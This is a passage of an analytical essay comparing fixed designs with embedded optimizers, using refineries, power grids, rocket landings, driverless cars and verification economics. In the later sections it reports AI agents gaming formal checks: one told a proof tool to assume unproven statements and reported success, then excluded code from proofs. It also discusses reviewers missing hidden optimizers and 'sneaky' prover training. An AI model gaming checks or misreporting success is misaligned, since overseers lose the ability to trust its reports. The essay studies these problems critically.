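new odds = old odds × P(evidence if inferior) / P(evidence if unavailable)

Suppose someone starts with even odds between embedded optimizers being inferior and reliable ones merely having been unavailable. The evidence is that engineers have mostly built fixed artifacts. If embedded optimizers are inferior, this record was very likely, say 0.95. If reliable ones were unavailable, engineers had to build something else, so the record was almost as likely, say 0.90. The odds in favor of inferiority become 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, and its probability rises only from 50% to 51%. Adding more fixed artifacts, such as bridges, to the record hardly helps, because we would expect them under either hypothesis.

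What people do when a reliable optimizer first becomes available is much more informative. If optimizers are inferior, rapid adoption should be rare, though companies do sometimes buy bad equipment. If the likelihood of rapid adoption is 0.2 when optimizers are inferior and 0.8 when they had only been unavailable, then observing it multiplies the odds of inferiority by a quarter, to 0.26 to 1, and the probability of inferiority falls to about 21%. These likelihoods are illustrative. Someone who thinks companies often follow fashion might use 0.5 instead of 0.2, which would leave the probability of inferiority at 40%.

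### Refineries

Control theorists described predictive control well before industry used it. Lee and Markus outlined it in a 1967 textbook, but few plants then had a computer fast enough for the calculations. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) dates Shell Oil's first application to 1973. By the end of 1999, vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as five years earlier. Of the applications that vendors classified by industry, 67% were in refineries.

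Refineries also had an alternative that involved no search at run time. In the early 1960s Rudolf Kalman and others worked out how to calculate a controller's best constants in advance. The method spread in aerospace but had little effect on refineries, partly because it generally did not account for limits on valves and temperatures, and a refinery often makes the most money when it runs at several of these limits. Refinery processes also change as catalysts age, and they are hard to model from basic physics. Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture mattered even more, because many plant engineers did not know the method or thought it impractical.

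The savings come mainly from running closer to the limits. Suppose a reactor must stay below 500°C and its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 4°C. Operators who want a margin of three standard deviations must aim for 488°C. If a better controller halves the variation, they can aim for 494°C. At $10,000 a year for each extra degree, the change is worth $60,000 a year. Early users reported gains of this order, including $150,000 a year from one refinery column and $220,000 a year in energy from two columns at a PVC plant.

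The count of 4,600 is rough. Each vendor chose its own definition of an application, so one entry might be a controller for an entire chemical plant or a design copied into thousands of car engines. The total omits systems that oil companies built for themselves, and because it counts installations, it may include controllers that operators later switched off. In a typical plant, predictive control replaces only a middle layer of control logic. It sends new targets about once a minute to simpler PID controllers, which adjust the valves every second.

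### Power grids

Each day, a grid operator chooses which power plants will run the next day. Starting a plant costs money, many plants must stay on or off for several hours at a time, and power lines have limited capacity. With 1,100 plants, each on or off in each of 24 hours, there are 2^26,400 possible schedules, far more than the 10^20 branches in Soares's example of the biologist. But here the costs and limits are known, so a program can rule out enormous numbers of schedules without examining each one.

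Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott describe how PJM, which runs a very large electricity market in the eastern United States, came to use a method called mixed-integer programming. It works roughly as follows:

1. The solver temporarily allows a plant to be partly on, for example 0.4 on. This problem is much easier, and its solution gives a cost that no real schedule can beat.
2. The solver adds constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any good real schedule.
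3. If fractions remain, it divides the problem into branches and discards those that cannot contain the best schedule.
4. It stops when the best real schedule it has found is close enough to the lowest possible cost. PJM accepted a gap of 0.1% for its day-ahead market.

Engineers had long regarded the problem as intractable, and the history of one commercial solver shows why they changed their minds. On a test with 17 plants, version 3.0 took 1,687 seconds and version 6.5 took 98 seconds on the same kind of computer. On a realistic case with 593 plants, early versions found no solution, version 7.1 failed to reach the 0.1% target in half an hour, and version 9.0 reached it in 386 seconds. PJM began using the method in August 2004, soon after the optimizer became fast enough, which fits the unavailability hypothesis very well.

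But the new method replaced an older optimizer, so the comparison doesn't show what optimization adds to a fixed rule. PJM's estimate that customers would save $56 million also dates from two months before the launch, and two of the three engineers who described the project worked for the company that supplied the software.

MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, opened its energy market in 2005. INFORMS's *MISO Applies Operations Research to Energy and Ancillary Services Markets* reports that MISO sends power plants instructions every five minutes, and gives MISO's own estimate of the savings from 2007 to 2010, $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion. Optimization may account for little of such a total. According to Great River Energy's *MISO’s value proposition exceeds $5 billion in 2024*, energy markets and related services supplied $881 million to $974 million of the 2024 benefits. Members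 gained about three to four times as much from sharing spare capacity over a large region, which reduces the number of plants they need.

An independent estimate is lower. Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, compared areas that switched to market-based scheduling between 1999 and 2012 with areas that did not, and found that switching cut production costs by 5%. In that time, the share of American generating capacity under such markets rose from about 10% to 60%. Cicala notes that the older operators also used algorithms based on engineers' cost estimates. The 5% therefore measures the combined effect of auctions, wider trade and better coordination.

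Some of that coordination does require a central optimizer. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts. One company wants to send 150 megawatts east, which exceeds the limit on its own, and another wants to send 60 west. Together, their net flow is only 90 megawatts. Two companies might discover this by themselves, but hundreds of companies negotiating in pairs will miss many such combinations.

### Rocket landings

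Planners of Mars missions have traditionally handled uncertainty with a margin, much as bridge designers do. They calculate an ellipse in which the spacecraft is 99% likely to land and choose a site where the whole ellipse is safe. These ellipses are kilometers long, so the method cannot return a rocket to a ship. Blackmore, who worked on the Falcon 9 landings at SpaceX, writes in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* that the rocket has to land within about 10 meters of its target at sea.

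The rocket also cannot hover efficiently, so it must reach zero speed at exactly zero altitude. If it falls at 200 meters per second and its engine slows it by 20 meters per second every second, it needs 200²/(2 × 20) = 1,000 meters to stop. If the engine instead slows it by 21 and nothing corrects for this, the rocket stops after 952 meters, which is 48 meters too high, and starts to rise again. Wind also pushes it sideways.

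The purely vertical problem has had a general solution since the 1960s. Blackmore writes that the three-dimensional problem had none until researchers found ways to treat it as convex optimization. A convex problem is shaped like a bowl, so a program that moves downhill cannot get stuck in a false bottom, and engineers can guarantee it will finish in time. The rocket needs an answer in a fraction of a second and may have to replan if its hardware fails. SpaceX uses a program that generates fast, customized code to solve these problems on board.

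Engineers were still trying to reduce computing time well after the first landings. Sprague (2024), in *Onboard decision-making record*, reports that a University of Washington team had brought a landing algorithm's computing time under one second, as NASA requires for on-board guidance. Since SpaceX was already landing rockets regularly, this time limit apparently applied to a harder version of the problem.

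Qazinform's *SpaceX Falcon 9 booster makes record 37th flight with Starlink satellites* (2026) counts 654 Falcon booster landings by August 25, 2026. The figure leaves out failed attempts, so it isn't a success rate, but SpaceX evidently finds the method useful, having relied on it hundreds of times. Companies threw most boosters away before the optimizer was used, so it didn't displace a good fixed alternative.

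### Driverless cars

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and the public could ride in its driverless cars in Phoenix from 2020. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published their latest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and compares 11 types of crash with human rates calculated from mileage records and police-reported crashes. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where crashes that injured anyone were 96% less common.

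Waymo has since released figures for a much longer distance. According to these figures, as reported by EVwire, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and had 45 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. This implies about three actual crashes, compared with about 48 expected. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82% and 99%.

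The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was counting the same kind of event for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while about half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies met that standard, including 64 by driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate.

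Allowing for chance, that reduction is between roughly 60% and 76%, but the researchers' judgment about which crashes to count matters more. If they should have counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would be 36%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco reduction may look small because of inconsistencies in which crashes counted as reportable.

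Streetsblog USA also called the human safety standard "way too low". The average human driver is an easy comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, and a city choosing between robotaxis and better bus service might reasonably want another. But it matters more for the three hypotheses that a human driver is also an optimizer. Waymo's record compares an artificial optimizer with a human one, so it shows that reliable artificial drivers have become available, at least in parts of some cities. It doesn't show that they outperform a fixed solution, because nobody has one for ordinary streets.

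Adoption is also still at an early stage. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, while Americans drive more than 60 billion.

### Elevator operators and other reversals

Some cases suggest the opposite. In the early 20th century, elevators in large buildings had human operators, who worked the car with a lever, judged when it was level with the floor and chose the order of stops. Push-button elevators existed by the 1890s, mainly in smaller buildings, but operators remained common in large ones until after the Second World War. Once manufacturers offered systems that could run a whole group of elevators without operators, the job largely disappeared within a few decades. The economist James Bessen found that of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator was the only one that automation had eliminated by 2010.

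A simple rule replaced the elevator operator. An elevator going up answers every call it can serve on the way, then turns around and does the same going down. If it is at floor 3 going up and passengers inside have pressed 2, 5 and 8, it stops at 5, 8 and then 2, without comparing alternatives. Similarly, automatic telephone exchanges replaced switchboard operators, and timed traffic lights replaced police officers at many junctions.

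These cases count against the unavailability hypothesis, because people chose narrow controllers even though reliable human optimizers were already doing the work. If the replacements were 1.6 times as likely under the inferiority hypothesis as under the unavailability hypothesis, the 21% from the earlier example would rise to about 30%.

Elevators are weaker evidence than they first appear, however. Operators used little of their intelligence, because an elevator has only a few floors and little can happen on the way. A fixed rule, like the one compared with a nurse's judgment in the hospital example, therefore lost little by ignoring the details of each situation. Engineers also simplified the task with call buttons, automatic leveling and doors that reopen when they touch someone. Human optimizers must also be paid, while a program that searches may cost almost nothing per decision, so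 it can be worth using where a person would not be.

Elevator designers first replaced the human optimizer with a fixed rule, and later, in busy buildings, replaced that rule with a bounded optimizer. In many tall buildings, passengers now enter their destination in the lobby. The controller estimates how much delay each car would cause by taking them, and assigns the car that would cause the least.

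Large buildings took a long time to give up elevator operators, partly because passengers had to trust a car with nobody in charge and owners had to pay for new equipment. How quickly a technology is adopted therefore doesn't prove how well it works.

### Which problems and attempts enter the record

Solved problems are a biased sample, because people first solved the ones that suited their methods. Imagine 100 hard problems, of which 70 have good fixed solutions and 30 require an optimizer. Without reliable artificial optimizers, people might solve 60 of the 70 and only two of the 30. Then 60 of the 62 solved problems, or 97%, would have needed no optimizer, even though 28 of the 38 remaining problems, or 74%, require one.

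The real proportions are unknown, but rocket landing shows the same effect on a small scale. Engineers solved the vertical version in the 1960s and the three-dimensional one decades later. Someone surveying landing guidance in 1970 could have concluded that it didn't need on-board optimization.

Some problems that seem to need a reasoner today may have a fixed solution that nobody has thought of yet. In the 18th century, many astronomers expected sailors to find their longitude by measuring the Moon's position and making long calculations. John Harrison solved the problem instead with a clock that kept accurate time at sea.

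Another bias favors optimizers, because failed attempts are less likely to be made public. Suppose companies try 40 embedded optimizers and ten succeed. If all ten successes but only three of the 30 failures become public, the published success rate is 77%, while the true rate is 25%. Almost all the adoption figures also come from organizations with an interest in the result. Vendors supplied the counts of predictive controllers, and MISO calculated its own savings.

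Driverless cars show how gaps in the record arise. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, but could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo had provided its mileage. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The best-documented fleet is therefore the most successful one. Regulators' caution also keeps some components out of the record altogether.

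For the same reason, we shouldn't multiply the evidence from the adoption cases as if they were independent. Four independent cases, each cutting the odds of inferiority to a quarter of their previous value, would reduce its probability to 0.4%. But all four depended on faster computers and better algorithms, and people who look for examples of adoption tend to find successes.

### What the adopted optimizers have in common

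Despite these biases, the adoption cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that embedded optimizers are generally inferior. Refineries installed thousands of them and kept ordering more. SpaceX has used on-board optimization for landings, where a wrong answer destroys the rocket. The cases are much less useful for choosing between the other two hypotheses, because the adopted systems are so similar to one another.

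| System | What it chooses | Objective | How far ahead it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery controller | Flows and targets for simpler controllers | Stay near profitable settings | Until its adjustments have taken full effect |
| Grid scheduler | Which plants run, and at what output | Lowest total cost | Usually one to seven days |
| Rocket guidance | A path and the thrust to follow it | Reach the target at rest, with enough fuel | The rest of the landing |
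| Driverless car | Route, steering and speed | Complete the trip safely | One trip |

People set all these objectives in advance, and none of the systems can choose a new kind of action. Qin and Badgwell found that every predictive control product they surveyed let engineers set hard limits on each input and on how fast it could change. One widely used product switches itself off if its plan ends too far from the intended steady state.

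If the bounded-only hypothesis is true, people should adopt such systems about as readily as they would under unavailability. Suppose someone starts with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses and uses the earlier likelihoods, with 0.90 and 0.80 for both unavailability and bounded-only. After the adoption evidence, inferiority has a probability of about 12% and the other two have 44% each. More examples of refinery controllers would lower the 12% but would not help distinguish between the other two.

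The cases therefore support one part of the bounded-only hypothesis, that bounded optimizers make good components, but provide almost no evidence for the other part, that open-ended ones do not. Testing the second part would require open-ended artificial optimizers that were known to be reliable, and supporting it would require finding that they were still worse than the alternatives. Nothing in refineries or power grids comes close to such a test. The only open-ended optimizers with a long record are human beings, and companies and governments have kept using them despite the cost of supervising them.

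Having a narrow set of actions also helped make the optimizers in this record reliable. Engineers could make a refinery controller reliable because they could study the worst thing it might do, and they could guarantee that a landing program would finish because they had reduced the problem to a convex one. We therefore can't tell whether buyers wanted bounded optimizers for their own sake or wanted reliable ones and could get them only in bounded form.

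Driverless cars come closest to separating the two. Nobody can list everything that may happen on a street, but the car can do little more than steer, speed up and slow down. The IIHS study suggests that engineers can now build reliable optimizers for some tasks where the possible situations can't be listed. In Soares's problem of curing cancer, the possible actions can't be listed either. The same is true of AI agents that write and run programs, and companies have given these agents more freedom as they improved, though mostly within set phases and permissions. The bounded-only hypothesis will become less likely if companies continue to remove those limits because the agents work well without them, and more likely if agents keep causing damage whenever their permissions widen, even after they have become reliable at narrow tasks.

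## How the method of evaluation decides which solution wins

The engineering reply's third premise is that a realistic evaluation of solutions counts the cost of embedding an optimizer. Companies, regulators and AI systems that rank plans evaluate solutions in different ways, and they can rank the same two designs in opposite orders. A simple score shows where they disagree:

score = B − V − p × L

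B is the benefit of the solution, V is the cost of verifying it, p is the probability that it fails badly, and L is the loss if it does.

| Design | Benefit | Verification | Chance of failure | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 5 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 94 |
| With an embedded optimizer | 130 | 25 | 2% | 1,000 | 85 |

The optimizer does the job 30% better, but the fixed design wins by nine points. If engineers could reduce the optimizer's chance of failure to 1.1%, the designs would tie, and below that the optimizer would win. In general, the optimizer wins if its chance of failure is below

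fixed design's chance of failure + (extra benefit − extra verification cost)/L

which in this example is 0.001 + (30 − 20)/1,000 = 0.011.

The size of the loss matters a great deal:

| Loss | Fixed design | Embedded optimizer | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.9 | 103 | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 94 | 85 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 85 | −95 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −5 | −1,895 | 0.11% |

When a failure does little harm, as with a frozen video, the better performer wins even if it fails fairly often. As the loss from a failure grows, the extra benefit matters less, until the optimizer has to be almost exactly as reliable as the fixed design. At a loss of 100,000, neither design is worth building.

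Larger losses also raise the cost of verification, because testers have to demonstrate a lower chance of failure. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1.1%, they need about 271 trials without a failure. To show that it is below 0.2%, they need about 1,500. If each trial costs 0.05, 271 trials cost about 14, which is within the budget of 25, but 1,500 cost 75. An optimizer that cost 75 to verify would score at most 55 even if it never failed. The fixed design scores 85 at that level of loss, so testing alone could not justify the optimizer.

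A new environment can favor either design. Suppose that in unfamiliar situations the fixed design's benefit falls to 20 and its chance of failure rises to 1%, while the optimizer's benefit falls only to 110 and its chance of failure rises to 6%. With a loss of 1,000, the optimizer wins if more than 31% of situations are unfamiliar. But if its chance of failure in unfamiliar situations is above 8%, it loses even when every situation is unfamiliar. Soares's argument that hard problems need a reasoner relies on the fixed design doing badly in situations nobody foresaw, but those are also the situations where the optimizer's makers have the least evidence about its reliability.

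### Who counts which terms

Most AI benchmarks, including SWE-bench, score only outcomes. The optimizer scores 130 on such a test, and the fixed design scores 100. A failure during the test counts as one more unsolved problem, so a 2% failure rate would lower the optimizer's score only to about 127. The score does not include the damage the same failure would do at a hospital or a bank.

Safety certifiers have nearly the opposite problem, since they can overlook a solution's benefit. If their standard sets a maximum failure rate of 1%, they would reject the optimizer, which is the right decision in this example. But they would also reject it if its benefit were 200, which would give it a score of 155.

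An insurer who covered the whole loss would have to charge at least the average claim, which is 1 for the fixed design and 20 for the optimizer. A buyer who paid these premiums would therefore rank the two in the same order as in the full score. For a new kind of optimizer, though, the insurer has no past claims from which to estimate p, and may charge much more or refuse coverage.

Companies may also leave out losses that fall on other people. If a company has assets of 200, it can lose at most 200, even if its product does 1,000 of damage. Counting only its own losses, the company scores the fixed design at 94.8 and the optimizer at 101, so it prefers the optimizer. A law requiring insurance for the full 1,000 would reverse that choice.

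For the original argument, the most important evaluator is an AI asked for the best plan. Wentworth's imagined list ranks plans by how likely they are to work, so it scores only outcomes. Drexler's design service could also consider how hard a design is to verify, but only if somebody adds that constraint. An AI that searches for plans will judge them as careful engineers do only if its developers specify such a score or it learns one from them.

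### What forgoing agents might cost

The example's extra benefit of 30 is invented. For a whole economy, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, estimated what the benefit of AI agents might be. He compared two imaginary futures up to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace both, and each is at least as productive as a person. Their output is

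Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace. If agents did as much work as all the humans, the labor term would double and output would rise by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 1.57. Agents can also work as researchers, which makes A grow faster.

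Across 1,000 simulations, growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise that average a lot. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World's economy would be only about 65% larger.

Sytsma then calculated that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the lost growth. The lower figure applies to a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the explosive simulations. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 years of output at the 2025 level. Forgoing agents would be worthwhile if they raised its probability by more than about 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 points.

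These figures cover only the benefit term of the score. Sytsma assumed that developers had aligned AI with human aims, that the economy adjusted without unemployment or political conflict, and that agents were perfect substitutes for workers. Tool World also grows slowly by design, because the human population limits its growth. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support, an input that Sytsma varied a thousandfold and classed as highly speculative.

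The comparison also overstates how much a society would lose by following the engineering reply. Under that reply, finished products contain no optimizers, but agents can still design the products, as they did when they built a C compiler. A society that used agents this way would gain many extra researchers, and Sytsma names the growth of the research workforce as one of the two main sources of Agent World's advantage. It would therefore lose only part of that advantage, though we can't tell from his model how much.

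### Competitors who accept the risk

A company might count every term correctly and still choose the optimizer because its rival will. Suppose two companies sell competing products. If only one uses an optimizer, it attracts some of the other's customers, so its benefit rises to 150 while the other's falls to 60. With the original costs and risks, the first company's scores are:

| First company's design | Rival uses a fixed design | Rival uses an optimizer |
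|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 94 | 54 |
| With an embedded optimizer | 105 | 85 |

Each company does better with the optimizer, whatever its rival does. Both end up with 85, although each would have had 94 if both had kept fixed designs. Gwern's argument from competition therefore doesn't depend on anybody ignoring the risks. The certifier's 1% limit would return both companies to 94, but only if it applied to both.

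Sytsma's model suggests how strong the pressure to hurry could be. If agents can begin to multiply themselves one year earlier, the gain is worth about 60% of annual GDP, though the figure is between 20% and 380% in most of the simulations. He modeled a single economy with no rivals, so the result doesn't show how countries or companies would compete for that gain.

Competition can also put companies that take risks at a disadvantage. Cruise, for example, lost its funding after its accident in San Francisco, while Waymo kept expanding. This correction works when a failure is visible and hurts mainly the company responsible. It does not protect against a failure large enough to harm the careful companies too.

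The objection therefore doesn't change the reply's conclusion that good solutions need not contain optimizers, but it weakens any prediction that people will choose the ones without optimizers.

### Optimizers that the evaluator does not notice

Reviewers can subtract points for an optimizer only if they recognize it. In a proposal thousands of pages long, they could easily miss one of the indirect methods Armstrong described for turning a tool into an agent.

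Suppose an AI submits 100 proposals, 20 of which contain an embedded optimizer. Reviewers recognize 15 of these and reject them, which reduces the share of optimizers from 20% to about 6%. But the other five still offer a benefit of 130, and the reviewers score them as fixed designs, at 130 − 5 − 1 = 124. The real fixed designs score 94, so the reviewers choose one of the five every time. Nobody has tested it as an optimizer, so its chance of failure might be 5% instead of 2%. Its true score would then be 130 − 5 − 50 = 75, worse than if the reviewers had knowingly accepted an optimizer and paid to verify it.

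This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. The reviewers are selecting for their own mistakes, as in the optimizer's curse. If developers also train the AI on the reviewers' scores, it will learn to submit more of the kinds of proposals that reviewers misjudge.

Recent software projects have produced milder versions of the problem. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it with an automatic proof tool. When one agent could not prove some of the required statements, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp added a rule against this, but the agent then began excluding pieces of code from the proof, which had much the same effect. Philipp could not ban exclusions completely because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately needs them.

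In another project, the agent had disclosed the problem, but nobody read the disclosure. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a theorem that was supposed to show that files survive a crash. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every crash, so it proved nothing about whether files survive. The disclosure was one bullet point in a long design document, and the researchers learned of the problem only when they asked an agent to confirm that all the projects were finished.

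Both cases show how a serious flaw can get past expert reviewers even when a machine checks every step, though neither case involved a hidden optimizer. Penalizing anything the reviewers can't understand would be safer than penalizing visible optimizers. It would remove the advantage of hiding an optimizer in a complicated design, but it would also penalize harmless complicated designs.

### The price of checkable answers

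Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured what one form of this policy costs. They trained a strong language model, the prover, to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The training repeated two steps:

1. The verifier practiced telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
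2. The prover played one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.

Training for checkable solutions improved accuracy half as much as training only for correct answers, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The researchers called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. However, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they judged solutions from training only for correctness. The sneaky role is also relevant to hidden optimizers, because as training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at spotting the flaws in the sneaky ones.

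*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original accuracies as about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other. If requiring the optimizer in the example to be checkable also reduced its benefit by a quarter, that benefit would fall from 130 to 97.5, below the fixed design's 100 even before subtracting verification costs or risk.

It may be possible to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. Together, the two models got 56.9% of problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained in roughly the original way. Kim and Lee used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

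Both experiments relied on problems with known answers. Nobody has a large collection of plans for curing cancer that are reliably labeled by whether they contain a dangerous optimizer, so it is unclear how developers would train a verifier to detect one.

### Cheaper verification through AI

If AI made verification easy, one of the main disadvantages of embedding an optimizer might disappear. Language models have very quickly become better at proving software correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. On pure verification tasks in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

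Small programs are much easier to verify than large systems. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for entire code repositories, notes that a proof about one function may depend on facts about many others, and that changing one piece of code can invalidate proofs elsewhere. By 2026, however, researchers were using agents to verify whole systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. Their agents wrote most of the proof, which is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. If the two worked full time without other help, the project took less than one person-year. The proof of seL4, a kernel of similar length, took about 20 person-years.

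The comparison is rough because the theorems differ. The xv6 proof covers the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct, but it does not show that one process cannot leak data to another. The researchers also had to invent most of the abstractions, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. When they gave an agent a goal they did not yet fully understand, it sometimes produced new lemmas for days without making progress.

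Fixed software is also easier to change when its proofs take less work. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich edited the xv6 kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. One new feature in seL4 had taken about a person-year to re-verify, though the changes to xv6 may have been smaller.

Philipp estimates that agents reduced the human effort of verification by a factor of 20 to 40. For one encryption program, he spent about six hours supervising agents, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. He calls this single comparison illustrative. For most of his programs, the agents proved only that the code would not crash or read the wrong memory, not that it worked correctly. In a program for secure connections, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered their order, and the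 mistake appeared only when the program could not communicate with standard software.

The effect of cheaper verification on the ranking depends on which designs it reaches:

| Change to the original example | Fixed design | Embedded optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 85 |
| Verification costs a tenth as much for both | 98.5 | 107.5 |
| Verification costs a tenth as much for the fixed design only | 98.5 | 85 |
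| Spending stays the same, but the optimizer's chance of failure falls to 0.5% | 94 | 100 |

When verification becomes easier across the board, optimizers gain more than fixed software because they took more work to verify. In practice, fixed software has benefited most, since a proof needs a specification and somebody can usually write one for a kernel or an encryption routine. Bounded optimizers could benefit too. Engineers can specify that a controller must never let a furnace exceed a certain temperature, and an AI might prove that it never does. For an agent told to run a company, nobody can write down everything that would count as a failure, so making proofs easier leaves most of p unchanged.

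Proofs about fixed software can still help an open-ended agent indirectly, by limiting the damage it can do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox to xv6, a restricted mode for running unverified programs. They proved that a program in the sandbox cannot corrupt the kernel or alter any file it wasn't already given access to. In the example, if a verified sandbox reduced the optimizer's possible loss from 1,000 to 200, the optimizer's score would rise from 85 to 101, and it would beat the fixed design without becoming more reliable.

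The sandbox has to leave some channel open for the program to be useful, and the proof doesn't cover what passes through it. In xv6, a sandboxed program can still write to the screen, so it could display a fake command prompt that the user couldn't detect until they restarted the machine. An agent that manages someone's email needs much wider access, so a sandbox that left it useful would rule out a smaller share of the harm it could do.
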